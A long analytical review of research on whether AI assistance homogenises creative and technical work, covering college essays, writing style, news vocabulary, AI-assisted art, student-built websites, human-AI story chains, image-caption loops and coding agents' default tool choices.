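Most of these tasks took a few minutes and produced at most a few sentences. Doshi and Hauser suggest that AI ideas might have less influence on longer stories, because a three-sentence summary determines only a small part of a long story. But a novelist can consult the AI again for every chapter, and an experiment with a single request can't measure the effect of doing that.

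The fixed prompts probably exaggerate the effect, since people normally write their own requests and can reply to what they get. Other restrictions reduce it. Doshi and Hauser's writers, for instance, could not paste the AI's text, while many people who use a chatbot for a speech or an advertisement can. The effect in ordinary use could therefore be smaller or larger than in the experiments.

Most participants were recruited and paid through the website Prolific, and had little to lose by writing something ordinary. Dong and Yakura paid £3.50 for a task that typically took 20 minutes. Doshi and Hauser paid no bonus for good or original stories and did not recruit professional writers. Professionals have more reason to stand out, but they may also accept obvious suggestions to meet deadlines.

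People who work without AI are also becoming harder to find. Doshi and Hauser removed three writers from their unaided group who admitted using it. Wan and Kalman also removed three for this reason, from a group only about a third as large. Dong and Yakura ended 65 sessions because participants repeatedly switched to another browser tab or window. Undetected AI use in the unaided groups would probably make the measured effect smaller.

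Almost all of these results depend on embeddings, which mix ideas with expression. In the metaphor experiment, AI help with explanations appeared to reduce diversity or leave it unharmed depending on which sentence Dong and Yakura measured. Doshi and Hauser embedded whole stories, so their score can't show whether the AI-assisted writers used the same plots or told different plots in a similar way. To find out, researchers could have readers sort the 293 stories by plot, without knowing which writers had AI help, and then count the different plots in each experimental group.

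## Has published writing and art become more alike since AI came into use?

Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the ideas in American college essays have become more alike, and so has the style of stories and research abstracts posted online. Artists who adopted AI image tools have made less novel pictures on average. Pooled laboratory results show that AI can make work more alike, but field studies are needed to tell whether it has done so in real work. The field studies did not randomly assign writers and artists to use AI, so other changes in the same years could explain part of what they found.

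### Personal statements

Applicants to American colleges usually write a personal statement, an essay about themselves meant to set them apart. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared the statements of 372,793 applicants to four universities before and after ChatGPT's release. The later essays used more varied words, but their ideas varied less from sentence to sentence, and the essays were less distinct from one another.

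Suppose an applicant's draft uses the word "sad" four times and moves from a lost football match to a sick dog to a joke about algebra. A chatbot's version might use "disheartened", "crestfallen", "subdued" and "despondent", and be entirely about what the match taught the applicant about resilience. That version has a more varied vocabulary but fewer ideas. If other applicants' chatbot versions are also about resilience, the essays become more alike.

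The comparison identifies AI use only by date, since applicants could not have used ChatGPT before its release. *Impersonal Statements*, an earlier version of the study with over 160,000 essays, reports checks that ruled out existing trends and the pandemic as explanations. Other changes that began at about the same time as ChatGPT are harder to rule out. In June 2023, for example, the US Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions but let applicants keep writing about how race had affected their lives. Some applicants may have changed what they wrote about in response, and the shifts in the essays were strongest among minority applicants.

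Three controlled experiments strengthen the case that AI caused the change. Using AI led to the same combination of more varied words and more similar ideas, including among applicants from the original sample. Moon and colleagues also found a likely mechanism, which is that varied words and varied ideas tend to go together when people write, but this link was weaker or even reversed in AI writing. The experiments show that AI can produce the pattern, but not how much of the change in the 372,793 statements it caused.

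### Why the later essays seemed more creative

Raters judged the essays written after ChatGPT's release to be more creative. Moon and colleagues attribute this to more varied wording, which outweighed the loss from less varied ideas. The result held even when human and AI raters considered many essays together, which might have made the repetition easier to notice.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (Moon, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), examined the ratings more closely. It used a scoring model trained on 22 creativity researchers' ratings of 370 essays from before ChatGPT. On essays left out of the training, the model's scores correlated at 0.82 with the experts' average ratings.

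The team then measured how far each essay's ideas lay from the common clusters of ideas. In essays written by people, each additional standard deviation of distance was associated with a creativity score 0.67 standard deviations higher, compared with only 0.05 in essays written by GPT-5-mini. A high score for an AI essay is therefore almost no indication of whether its ideas are unusual. The scoring model may have learned to reward varied wording because, in the older essays, it usually came with original ideas.

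The follow-up also includes evidence on whether the ideas that AI tends to leave out are worth having. Among about 8,700 essays from before ChatGPT, those furthest from the AI's ideas scored higher for creativity, and the students who wrote them had slightly higher test scores and college grades. But the sample includes only students who were admitted and enrolled, so any unusual essays that put admissions officers off would be missing.

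GPT-5-mini also received only the essay question and a target length. Real applicants who use AI can tell it about their families and hobbies, so their essays probably differ from one another more than the model's did.

### The range of writing styles

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) measured style rather than ideas. It covers stories from a Reddit writing forum, local news from the American site Patch, and abstracts of computer-science preprints. The texts date from January 2018 to November 2024, except for the news, which ends in November 2023.

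For each text, the researchers computed five measures of complexity, such as the share of different words and the average distance between grammatically linked words. They then calculated how much the texts in each month differed on these measures:

variance = the average of (a text's score − the month's average score)²

The variance is high in a month with both plain and ornate stories, and would be zero if every story were equally ornate. The researchers averaged the variances of the five measures to get one figure per month.

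To estimate AI use, they ran the texts through Binoculars, a detector that flags text that language models can predict unusually well. They then tested whether adding the share of flagged texts in earlier months improved predictions of the variance based on its own past values.

| Texts | Number | Variance before ChatGPT | Variance after | Did AI use help predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit stories | 318,490 | No clear trend | Steady fall | Yes |
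| Preprint abstracts | 80,238 | Already falling | Fell nearly three times as fast | Yes |
| Patch news | 379,583 | Slight rise | Sudden drop, then a slow fall | No clear link |

The link to AI use is weaker than it may appear from the table. For Reddit, the test used the previous 20 months of both series, so it estimated about 40 quantities from only about 60 months of data. The news data end just a year after ChatGPT's release, so the lack of a link there means little. The sudden drop in the news data is also hard to attribute to ChatGPT, because few contributors can have switched to it in its first weeks. A change in who was writing for the site might explain the drop better.

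The test also can't show how much of each fall is due to AI. For the abstracts, the earlier trend accounts for more than a third of the later rate of decline. Comparing flagged and unflagged texts from the same month would be a more direct check.

The 21% to 50% fall in variance reported in the paper's summary comes from a separate test, not from the published texts. Sourati and colleagues had three AI models rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. The variance usually fell, but it rose by 23% when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, a change that narrowly missed statistical significance. Because the models rewrote every text, the test shows what might happen if everybody used AI this way.

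Rewriting also removed clues about the author. A classifier that predicted the age group of members of Congress from their speeches scored 0.35 on the originals and 0.26 on the rewritten versions, compared with 0.24 for random guessing.

### Words and ideas

Stylistic variety can fall across texts even if the words within each text become more varied, so this finding and the one about personal statements can both be true. The personal-statement study measured the variety of words within an essay, while Sourati and colleagues measured how much texts differ from one another in such qualities. Suppose three writers use 40, 60 and 80 different words per hundred, and after they start using AI the figures are 70, 75 and 80. The average rises from 60 to 75, but the gap between the lowest and highest figures shrinks from 40 to 10. In the published texts, average complexity did rise while the variance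 fell.

It is less clear whether AI changes people's ideas when they only ask it to polish their prose. Sourati and colleagues conclude that rewriting preserved the core meaning, because 87% of rewritten texts had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to their originals. Four of the researchers compared 20 pairs themselves and found almost no differences in content. But a rewritten text can stay close to its original and still lose a detail that made the original distinctive.

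In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had AI models revise essays that people had written in 2021. The models changed the meaning significantly even when asked only for grammar edits. On a map of embeddings, human revisions moved the essays a short way in various directions, while AI revisions moved them a long way in much the same direction. Essays that all move equally far in the same direction end up as far apart as they began, so this result alone is not evidence of convergence.

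The experiment with human writers is more revealing. Extensive AI use led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question they were meant to answer. The essays therefore differed less in opinion as well as in style.

### Shared vocabulary in the news

Many people have noticed that certain words, such as "delve", became more common after ChatGPT's release. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, looked for such words in the news. For each language, GPT-4.1-mini received the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences from 2020 and 2021 and wrote its own endings. Juzek then scored each word by how much more often it appeared near the start of the model's endings than of the journalists':

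score = ln(share of the model's endings with the word / share of the journalists' endings with the word)

The verb "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's English endings and 16 of the journalists', a score of about 5.75. In 24 of the 34 languages, verbs with similar meanings were among the words the model favoured most.

Juzek took the 20 words in each language that the model most favoured compared with journalists, and tracked them in real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, their use rose in 26 languages and fell in eight, with an average increase of 15.1%. Use of comparison words, which the model and the journalists had used about equally often, fell by 4.5% on average. Use of the favoured words rose by 25.5% in English and 70.8% in German, but fell by 33.2% in Persian.

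The study doesn't identify which articles involved AI. Journalists may have used a chatbot or picked up the words from reading AI text. Some of the words were already becoming slightly more common before 2022. The mix of news sites in the collection also changes from year to year, and Juzek could not correct for this because the collection stores sentences without their sources. The comparison words partly address this problem, since a general change in the collection might have affected them too, but new outlets could still favour one set of words over the other.

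Even if AI caused the whole rise, this would not show that news stories had become more alike. If reporters replace some uses of "said" with "emphasized", their vocabulary becomes more varied, because a rare word has replaced a very common one. The stories may also report different events and reach different conclusions. Juzek notes that the results don't mean languages are becoming more similar overall, and cites a study of English news that found more AI-style vocabulary but no clear evidence of homogenisation.

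### More pictures, less novelty in each

Zhou and Lee (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, studied over 4 million artworks by more than 50,000 users. They measured the novelty of each picture's content (its main objects and how they relate) separately from the novelty of its visual style.

Zhou and Lee found that after artists adopted AI, the average novelty of their content fell, but the novelty of their most original content rose. Some increase at the top is expected when people make more pictures, because they have more chances to produce an unusually original one. Novelty in style fell both on average and at its peak. This is nearly the opposite of the college essays, where the surface became more varied and the ideas less so.

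Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who Expands the Human Creative Frontier with Generative AI*, examined how artists' work changed as they adopted different image models over time, comparing them with similar artists who did not use AI. At first, the AI users contributed more novel works in total because they produced more, although a smaller share of their works was novel. A small group of artists accounted for most of the gain.

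The total number of novel pictures can rise even as the share that are novel falls. According to *Generative AI, Human Creativity and Art*, a summary by Boston University's Digital Business Institute, artists in the 2024 study doubled their output in the first month after adopting AI, then settled at about 25% above their old level. Suppose a group of artists used to post 1,000 pictures a month, of which 10% were novel, and that with AI the share falls to 6%. The number of novel pictures would rise from 100 to 120 in the first month, then fall to about 75 a month.

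| Period | Pictures | Share novel | Novel pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| First month with AI | 2,000 | 6% | 120 |
| Later months | 1,250 | 6% | 75 |

In the first month, the site gains 20 more novel pictures than usual, but a picture chosen at random is less likely to be novel. Once output settles, the number of novel pictures also falls below its usual level. With 25% more pictures than usual, at least 8% would have to be novel to prevent that fall. The shares are invented, but they show why a gain that depends on output may not last.

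AI doesn't always increase output much. *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024) found that creators on the art site Pixiv who used AI uploaded 2.2 works per active day, compared with 1.2 for others. But the typical creator who used AI had posted five works in total, compared with four for the typical one who didn't.

Both art-platform studies identify AI use by artist, which is more precise than comparing everything before and after a date. But artists choose whether and when to adopt AI. Someone who has just decided to post every day, or to sell simple prints, may take up an image generator for that reason, and their work would have become less novel anyway. Matching can account for an artist's past record, but not for a new plan like this. Artists who hide their AI use may also be counted in the comparison group, which would make the measured effect smaller.

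### Avoiding phrases that sound like AI

One reply is that people have learned to recognise AI writing and now avoid sounding like it, as they have good reason to do. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), five admissions officers at an American master's programme rated essays and guessed which ones AI had written. They guessed moderately well and gave lower ratings to the essays they suspected. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the essay and whether a detector had flagged it.

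Isley and colleagues also looked at real admissions decisions from 2023 and 2024. For each essay that the detector flagged as mainly AI-written, an applicant's chance of admission was about 1.5 percentage points lower than that of similar applicants.

Some writers avoid patterns common in AI writing. In *Do You "Delve"?*, a contributor to the Blog of the APA reports giving up the word "delve". *Emergent AI-Assisted Discourse* (2023) is a case study of a second-language writer who noticed that ChatGPT kept using words such as "harness". She also found its ideas much alike, so she relied on it less. In *Why AI Use in Admissions Essays Is Rising*, AdmissionsConsultants advises applicants to avoid "overly polished, generic phrasing".

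These cases don't show how common avoidance is. The best larger-scale evidence is the research on scientific writing that Juzek cites. It suggests that the most notorious words may decline after publicity while other words that AI favours keep spreading. Writers may be deleting the notorious words, but newer models may also be using them less.

In 2025, Isley and colleagues found that 56% of applicants to the master's programme had submitted at least one essay that the detector flagged with high confidence as mainly AI-written, although the programme prohibited such essays. The true share is probably higher, since detectors miss some AI text.

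Avoiding certain words also does little to make ideas more varied. An applicant who changes "delve into" to "look at" is still writing about how losing a football match taught them resilience.

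## Does handing over more of the decisions make the results more alike?

Handing every decision to AI seems to make work more alike, at least in short stories. When people keep some of the decisions, which ones they keep matters more than how many. No study has yet increased the amount of delegation step by step to see whether similarity rises with it.

### What the hypothesis predicts

The delegation hypothesis is that specified choices stay varied and delegated choices converge. Suppose a group of bakers each make a website, which involves ten choices, such as the layout, the typeface and the headline. If they all delegate the same share x of the choices, then

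average share of choices on which two sites match = (1 − x) × S + x × D

where S is the chance that two sites match on a choice that both bakers specified, and D is the chance that they match on one that both delegated. If S is 20% and D is 70%, bakers who delegate two of the ten choices will have sites that match on 30% of them. If they delegate eight, their sites will match on 60%.

The hypothesis is wrong if D is no larger than S, or if the specified choices become just as similar as the delegated ones. The second could happen if, for example, bakers who see the same AI layout all write similar headlines to fill it.

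Similarity would rise steadily with each delegated choice only if the choices also mattered about equally. Often they don't. The plot of a story, for example, affects the result far more than the hero's name does. People may also delegate the choices they care least about, which they might have made conventionally anyway. A fair test would therefore randomly assign each choice to the person or the AI.

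Dong and Yakura's metaphor experiment came close to testing this for a single decision, the choice of metaphor. When people chose their own metaphors and AI helped only with the explanations, their work as a whole became more alike, but the metaphors did not clearly do so. Burtch's programming contests offer a similar test for code.

### Seventy-three businesses, six kinds of website

Boussioux and colleagues studied people who delegated most of a design to AI. Graduate students on a business course each chose a different real business, such as a taco truck, a veterinary clinic or a wedding photographer, and built a promotional website for it. The course strongly recommended the vibe-coding service Lovable but allowed other AI tools. Students earned marks for "creative and original design that avoids generic AI aesthetics", and had to show their sites to someone at the business and to a possible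 customer.

The researchers compared embeddings of screenshots of 73 homepages. A clustering program put 64 of them, or 88%, into six groups. The largest group had 21 sites, each with a banner above a grid of identical cards. It included sites for two IT firms, a barber and an app about credit-card rewards. The number of groups depends on the program's settings, and ranged from three to twelve across 60 different settings.

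The similarity scores given earlier, a median of 49 for the closest match and an average of 23 for all pairs, don't depend on those settings. The details of the sites were also alike. About half of the sites' headings used one of two typefaces, Playfair Display or Cormorant Garamond, and half of the sites used Inter for their main text. On average, 63% of the screen was a neutral colour such as white, black or grey.

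People who ask for a website often don't specify such details, so these results fit the hypothesis. But the study didn't record who chose each typeface or colour. Some students may have asked for an elegant heading, or even for Playfair Display by name.

Boussioux and colleagues also argue that the designs were only about half as varied as the businesses. They compare an effective number of 21.6 types of business with a Vendi score of 12.0 for the designs, but these are different measures. The inverse Simpson index, which they used for the businesses, gives 6.0 for the designs. Even with the same measure, the result depends on how finely one sorts the businesses. The 21.6 comes from sorting them into 31 types, such as nail salons and yoga studios. With the paper's nine broad sectors, the effective number is about 7.1, only slightly above the 6.0 for the designs.

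### How the defaults survived

Nine students recorded themselves thinking aloud during their first building session, and an AI model then sorted their comments. Of their 440 judgements of the AI's output, 185 were about whether something worked, 154 were about how it looked, and only 15 (3.4%) mentioned originality.

The students also left out some of what they wanted, typing only 27 of the 38 wishes they voiced in the few minutes before eight of their prompts. One omitted wish was to avoid AI-generated images. Later prompts mostly reported faults or asked for small adjustments, such as a more "professional" or "modern" look.

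Boussioux and colleagues suggest that defaults survive because people leave much of a design unspecified and then don't check whether the result is distinctive. This is plausible, but nine recordings can't show whether students who checked more carefully ended up with more unusual sites. The researchers also hadn't finished hand-checking the AI's sorting. In written reflections after the project, 48 of 78 students did discuss distinctiveness or the generic look of AI work, although they knew their teacher would mark what they wrote.

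In a survey, students rated their satisfaction with the AI 6.4 out of 7 on average. Satisfaction had a correlation of 0.00 with how distinctive a student's site was, and students' ratings of their own site's quality had a correlation of 0.13 with distinctiveness, too weak to distinguish from chance. The paper calls this "authored ignorance", meaning that students felt they had authored their sites but could not see how ordinary the sites were. But the survey had no question about how original students thought their sites were, so the correlations can't show that they misjudged this. They show only that students with ordinary sites were about as satisfied as the rest.

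Another survey result fits the delegation hypothesis less well. Students rated how far they, rather than the AI, had led the work, and gave themselves 67 out of 100 on average. These ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with how unusual the students' sites were. We would expect a stronger correlation if keeping decisions makes work more distinctive. The 95% interval runs from −0.20 to +0.32, so a modest link is still possible, and one question about feeling in charge is a poor measure of how many decisions someone made. Counting the design choices that each student stated in their prompts would be a better test.

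Results for the top of the page fit the hypothesis better. The median similarity between a site and its closest match was 49 for whole pages but 28 for the first screen alone. Students may have worked hardest on the part that visitors see first and left more of the rest to the AI. But scores for a small part of a page are not strictly comparable with scores for the whole page, and nobody measured where the students' effort went.

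### Similar compared with which websites?

The study included no websites made without AI, which makes the score of 49 harder to interpret. The students shared a teacher, lectures, example sites and a marking scheme, and some appear to have pasted text from the assignment into their prompts. Any of these could have made their sites more alike.

Websites can become more alike without AI. In *Investigating the Homogenization of Web Design*, Goree, Doosti and colleagues (2021) traced a rise in similarity after 2007 using images of sites from 2003 to 2019 and interviews with designers. According to the project's results page, *Average Distance Decreases*, sites using code libraries that adapt pages to different screens tended to have more similar layouts, although some other libraries predicted less similar ones.

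People were already complaining about some of the features now associated with AI. Goree's article for The Conversation mentions large images with text on top, and three of the six groups of student sites open with a prominent photograph. If someone had collected 73 small-business websites in 2019, many of them might also have had a close match.

The size and even the direction of the AI effect depend on that missing comparison. The students' sites would be more varied than sites built from ordinary templates if the closest match for a template site typically scored 55, but much less varied if it scored 30. The earlier research can't supply the figure because it measured similarity differently. It also used a quite different sample, which TechRadar reports consisted of large American companies, heavily visited sites and award nominees.

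Boussioux and colleagues plan to run their analysis on custom-designed sites from before generative AI and on sites made with template builders. The template-built sites are probably the fairer comparison for a taco truck, since few taco trucks hire a design agency.

### One human role in a chain of AI writers

In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing delegation itself with a story-writing experiment. They divided the work into six steps: planning, writing, reviewing and revising a story, then reviewing and revising it again. For some stories, a different person did each step, and for others, OpenAI's older model GPT-4 Turbo did them all. In four mixed versions, people took one role and the AI did everything else.

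Each version had between 23 and 29 chains, spread over four story prompts. A story's variety score was one minus its average similarity to the other stories written from the same prompt in the same version. Across drafts and revisions, the all-human stories scored 0.53 and the all-AI stories 0.19. Readers nevertheless rated the AI stories more creative, giving them 5.10 out of 7, compared with 4.35 for the human stories.

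The table gives the variety of the final stories in the mixed versions.

| Role kept by people | Human steps out of six | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 1 | 0.358 |
| Writing | 1 | 0.278 |
| Reviewing | 2 | 0.214 |
| Revising | 2 | 0.401 |

The paper's text attributes the 0.401 to reviewing in one place, but its other results show that it belongs to revising.

The number of human steps doesn't predict the variety of the stories. People who reviewed took two steps, yet their chains were no more varied than those with no people. Chains where people did only the planning, a single step, were much more varied. A reviewer can ask for a different ending, but the AI reviser decides whether to write one, and Li and colleagues report that revisers mostly took little of the advice. Reviewing therefore left most of the choices to the AI. Li and colleagues compare reviewing to vibe coding, where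 people mainly check what the AI has built.

Stories also stayed more varied when people planned them than when people wrote the draft. The first drafts in these two versions were about equally varied, but two rounds of AI revision reduced the variety score by 0.04 in the chains where people had planned and by 0.076 in those where people had written. This is probably because AI revisers mostly reword and elaborate. They keep the plot, which a planner has influenced, but replace the wording, which is part of what a writer contributes.

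Revision by people can reduce variety too. In the all-human chains, variety fell by 0.11 between the first draft and the last. In one chain, a writer had strayed from the prompt with a story about a young man sleeping on a bench. The next reviser turned the scene into an AI's first experience of being conscious, which was closer to the prompt. Readers rated the new version as more creative, but revising stories to fit a shared prompt can also make them more alike.

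Of the mixed versions, the stories that people revised were the most varied, perhaps because no AI could overwrite the final changes. They also had the lowest average creativity rating of the four, 4.54, compared with 5.33 for stories that people had reviewed, though that difference could be due to chance.

The experiment has several weaknesses. Li and colleagues recruited people for each version separately instead of assigning them at random. They also used a fairly low temperature and the same random seed for every AI response, which probably made the AI stories more alike. When they raised the temperature and changed the seed each time, the all-AI stories became more varied, but they were still less varied than the human ones. The researchers also removed several off-topic stories about a dragon and a world without pain, because they suspected that different participants had taken them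 from the same source. If people had thought of them independently, removing them made the human stories look more varied than they were.

Other research supports the same conclusion about planning. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity* describes a randomised experiment, modelled on the New Yorker's cartoon caption contest, that tested where in the creative process work becomes more alike. Boussioux and colleagues summarise the article's overall conclusion as follows: AI help with ideas makes work more alike, whereas AI refinement of people's own ideas largely does not.

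### Better answers without clearly narrower ideas

Using AI may not always narrow people's ideas. Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026), in *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, found no clear sign that giving students a chatbot had this effect. Their trial had 1,053 first-year students at Bocconi University in Italy. The 45-minute session included writing a short recommendation to the university shop on how to get more former students to notice and buy its merchandise. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to receive access to ChatGPT, a short training in causal reasoning, both or neither.

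ChatGPT raised the average mark by 0.86 points on a five-point scale, from 2.09 in the group that had neither. Polish doesn't explain all of the gain, because 0.36 points remained after the researchers accounted for writing style, reasoning and the number and variety of ideas. The students' answers also moved closer to those of three experts. Yet ChatGPT had no detectable effect on how similar the students' main ideas were to one another.

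One explanation is that the students still made the most important choice themselves. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) points out that they had to decide what to ask, judge the replies and choose what to submit. But the trial randomised access to ChatGPT, not how much students delegated to it, so a student who asked it to correct a paragraph was in the same group as one who submitted its first answer. Unaided students may also have already had much the same ideas as each other, such as discounts for graduates, which would leave little variety for ChatGPT to reduce.

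The measure could also have missed a narrowing of ideas. According to the paper, it compares each student's main idea with those of all the other participants, including those in other groups. A student with ChatGPT but no training was compared with 196 others in the same group and 856 outside it. If ideas within the group had moved 0.10 closer together but only 0.023 further from everyone else's, the average would hardly have changed. Comparing ideas within each group would be more informative.

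The trial is also smaller than it looks, because only three classes had ChatGPT without the training. Its registered summary, *Causal Reasoning and AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2026), lists three hypotheses about the training, ChatGPT and their combination, but describes performance in terms of marks and expert solutions rather than the diversity of ideas. Renda reports in *Better evaluations with ChatGPT. Critical thinking broadens ideas* that the research was a collaboration with OpenAI. The result may still be right, but it is weak evidence that ChatGPT leaves ideas as varied as before.

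The training in causal reasoning, which taught students to explain why a proposal should succeed and when it might fail, made their main ideas more varied. It worked about as well for students who also had ChatGPT. Students with reasons of their own may be less likely to accept the first suggestion they see, although Asirvatham and colleagues did not trace how students reached their answers. However, other things being equal, answers that differed more from everyone else's received lower marks.

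### No human decisions at all

Delegation is most complete when AI makes every choice. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025) describes an experiment with such a system. One model drew a picture from a prompt, another described the picture in at most 50 words, and the description became the next prompt. The researchers repeated this 100 times for each of 100 varied starting prompts, which an AI had also written, and ran the whole experiment at seven temperatures.

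One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents, but its pictures moved on to people reading in a library and then to a luxurious red room. The final descriptions from all 700 runs fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and grand interiors. The researchers call these results "visual elevator music". Scenes also recurred when they tried 16 pairings of image and description models.

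The 12 groups are weaker evidence of convergence than they seem. The clustering method will divide any collection into groups, and Hintze and colleagues don't report how many it finds among the starting prompts. It also usually found more groups among the runs at a single temperature than among all 700 runs, which suggests the number depends partly on the sample. Some groups are very broad, such as sports and action imagery. Even so, unrelated prompts repeatedly led to scenes such as a lonely tree or a room with three tall windows, so the convergence is probably real. The paper's description of the final pictures as "nearly identical" is too strong.

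It is also unclear how much of the convergence comes from AI making the choices. Elgammal (2026), in *'Visual elevator music'*, notes that a caption loses detail whether a person or a machine writes it. Fifty words can't record everything in a picture, so the next model has to fill the gaps. Hintze and colleagues acknowledge that stories also drift towards familiar forms as they pass from person to person and are retold from memory. They didn't run any loops with people describing or illustrating, so the experiment can't show whether AI loses variety faster than people do.

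Repeated AI processing doesn't always make results more alike. In Li and colleagues' all-AI writing chains, variety rose slightly, by 0.024, between the first draft and the last. Much of that was probably rewording, and the stories were very similar to begin with. Each reviser also received the whole story instead of a short description of it, so it had less to reinvent.

The picture loops also leave out cases where a person makes some of the decisions, which matter most for judging whether similarity rises gradually with delegation. A person might choose the best of four pictures in every round, or write one caption in ten, and either might be enough to keep the runs from converging. Elgammal calls the loop a diagnostic tool and accepts that most people don't use AI this way, but concludes that cultural stagnation is "already happening". The experiment can't support that conclusion, because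 it included no audience and nobody who could reject a dull picture.

### The number of choices, or their importance?

The writing chains are the best evidence that delegation matters, because they compare full delegation, no delegation and several arrangements in between. But they are evidence against the idea that similarity simply depends on the share of decisions people hand over. The website survey doesn't support that idea either, although it measured delegation poorly.

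One way to defend the graded hypothesis is to weight each choice by how much of the work it settles. Having AI plan a story would then count for a lot, while having it review the story would count for little unless whoever revised it had to follow the advice. This is sensible, but researchers need to set the weights before seeing the results, because weights chosen afterwards can be made to fit almost any outcome. They could, for example, ask designers to estimate how much of a page each choice determines.

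A direct test could give several hundred people the same website builder and the same brief for a bakery. Researchers would randomly assign them to make none, three, six or all nine of the main design choices before the AI started. Some people would begin with the layout and others with the colours and typefaces. If the sites became steadily less alike as people made more choices, whichever they made first, that would support the idea that similarity depends on the number of choices left to the AI. If similarity fell only when people chose the layout, the importance of the choices would matter more than their number. If the sites were just as alike after nine choices as after none, that would cast doubt on even the basic hypothesis that handing over decisions makes results more alike.

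That last result is possible because people who have to choose sometimes make the same choice. For example, many people with no strong view on the colour of a bakery's website might pick brown. The test would therefore also need a group who made all nine choices without any AI, to show how much people's choices vary without it.

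## Which tools and methods do coding agents choose when the choice is left open?

When people ask a coding agent which tool to use, it often picks the same one every time for a given kind of project. Its pick isn't always the most popular tool, and it can change with the project, the agent and the model release. In established projects, agents seldom add a new tool. The tests of tool choice show how repetitive agents are, but not whether agents make software more alike, because the tests don't include what developers would have chosen on the same requests.

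### Four starter projects

The largest set of tests comes from Ong and Vikati's firm, Amplifying. Companies that make developer tools pay it to measure how often coding agents choose their products and to help them improve the result, which gives it a commercial reason to present agents' choices as important. But Ong and Vikati published their prompts, responses and analysis code, so others can check the counts.

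A February 2026 study ran Claude Code on four small starter projects: a task-management site built with Next.js (a web framework), a Python data-processing service, an invoicing app that runs in the browser, and a command-line tool. The prompts were open questions that never named a tool, such as "how do i deploy this?" They covered 20 categories, with five phrasings for each. Three Anthropic models (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6) answered each question three times in every project it applied to, which gave 2,430 responses. A separate Claude Code process then read each response and found a main recommendation in 2,073 of them.

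In some categories, almost all the picks went to one tool. GitHub Actions, a service that can test code automatically after each change, received 152 of the 162 picks in its category. Stripe received 64 of the 70 picks for payments. For interface components, 64 of the 71 picks went to shadcn/ui, a collection of ready-made buttons, menus and forms.

These counts leave out responses with no clear pick. Payments had 20 of those, so Claude Code chose Stripe in 71% of all 90 payment responses. Those 90 responses came from only two projects, so they are repeated answers to a few questions, not 90 separate cases. In 136 responses across the study, Claude Code asked a clarifying question, which gave the user a chance to make the choice.

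Ong and Vikati report that, with JavaScript and Python projects separated, the three models agreed on the top tool in 18 of the 20 categories. Their tables suggest less agreement. For example, Sonnet 4.5 mostly chose Prisma to connect the Next.js project to its database, while the two Opus models mostly chose Drizzle. Ong and Vikati don't count this as one of their two disagreements. If each category in each project counts separately, the models agreed in 38 of 54 cases, or 70%. Each model gave at most 15 responses per case, so some of the disagreements may be due to chance. All three models also come from one company, so their agreement is weak evidence that models in general agree.

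### Different projects, different defaults

Claude Code's choices depended heavily on the project. The table shows its most common pick by project for four decisions, with that pick's share of the picks in that project.

| Decision | Next.js site | Python service | Browser app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Vercel, 100% | Railway, 82% | Vercel, 100% |
| Database | PostgreSQL, 90% | PostgreSQL, 77% | Supabase, 70% |
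| User sign-in | NextAuth.js, 91% | Custom code, 100% | Custom code, 44% |
| File storage | Vercel Blob, 48% | Local files, 65% | AWS S3, 38% |

Ong and Vikati see this as evidence that the agent takes context into account. It does, but developers with the same kind of project often get the same tool, and the pooled figures can hide that repetition. Almost everyone who asked about sign-in for the Next.js site would have got NextAuth.js, and everyone with the Python service would have got custom code. Across all projects, the picks for sign-in look fairly divided, with 48% for custom code, 31% for NextAuth.js and most of the rest for Supabase.

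The database picks are also more alike than they first appear, because Supabase is a service built around a PostgreSQL database. Counting the two as one type raises the most common type's share of all database picks from 58% to 82%.

### Away from the middle of the road

Models do not simply choose the most common tool. Redux, a well-known library for keeping track of an app's changing data, got none of the 88 picks in its category despite its leading market position, while a newer library, Zustand, got 57. The models mentioned Redux 23 times and offered it twice as an alternative, so they had not overlooked it.

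The agents also favoured newer tools in other choices, particularly when they ran on newer models. Drizzle came out in 2022, three years after Prisma. It accounted for 21% of Sonnet 4.5's picks in the Next.js project, 60% of Opus 4.5's and 100% of Opus 4.6's.

Claude Code's most common choice in the study was to write the feature itself, which it did in 252 of the 2,073 picks. That total covers 12 categories, while most named tools compete in only one, so the ranking slightly favors custom code. But custom code also led two categories, with 52 of the 109 picks for sign-in and 55 of the 80 for feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of an app on and off. Ong and Vikati checked 50 of the custom answers by hand and found that about 80% were built from scratch.

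In *What Fable Actually Chooses* (2026), Ong and Vikati repeated the questions with newer models and found that custom code had become more common. It made up 21.4% of the picks for Claude Fable 5, compared with 11% for Sonnet 4.5. The difference was clearest in caching, which means keeping recent results so that the program doesn't have to fetch or compute them again. Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache, while Fable 5 did so in 57% of its caching picks.

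Fable 5 may write custom code partly for practical reasons. In one response, the reason given for writing the sign-in code from scratch was that Supabase required an account and keys that only the user could create. For 53 of its 163 custom solutions, Fable 5 also named a product that could replace them later, including Redis for all 16 custom caches. Developers who outgrow the custom version may therefore still end up using the same product as other developers.

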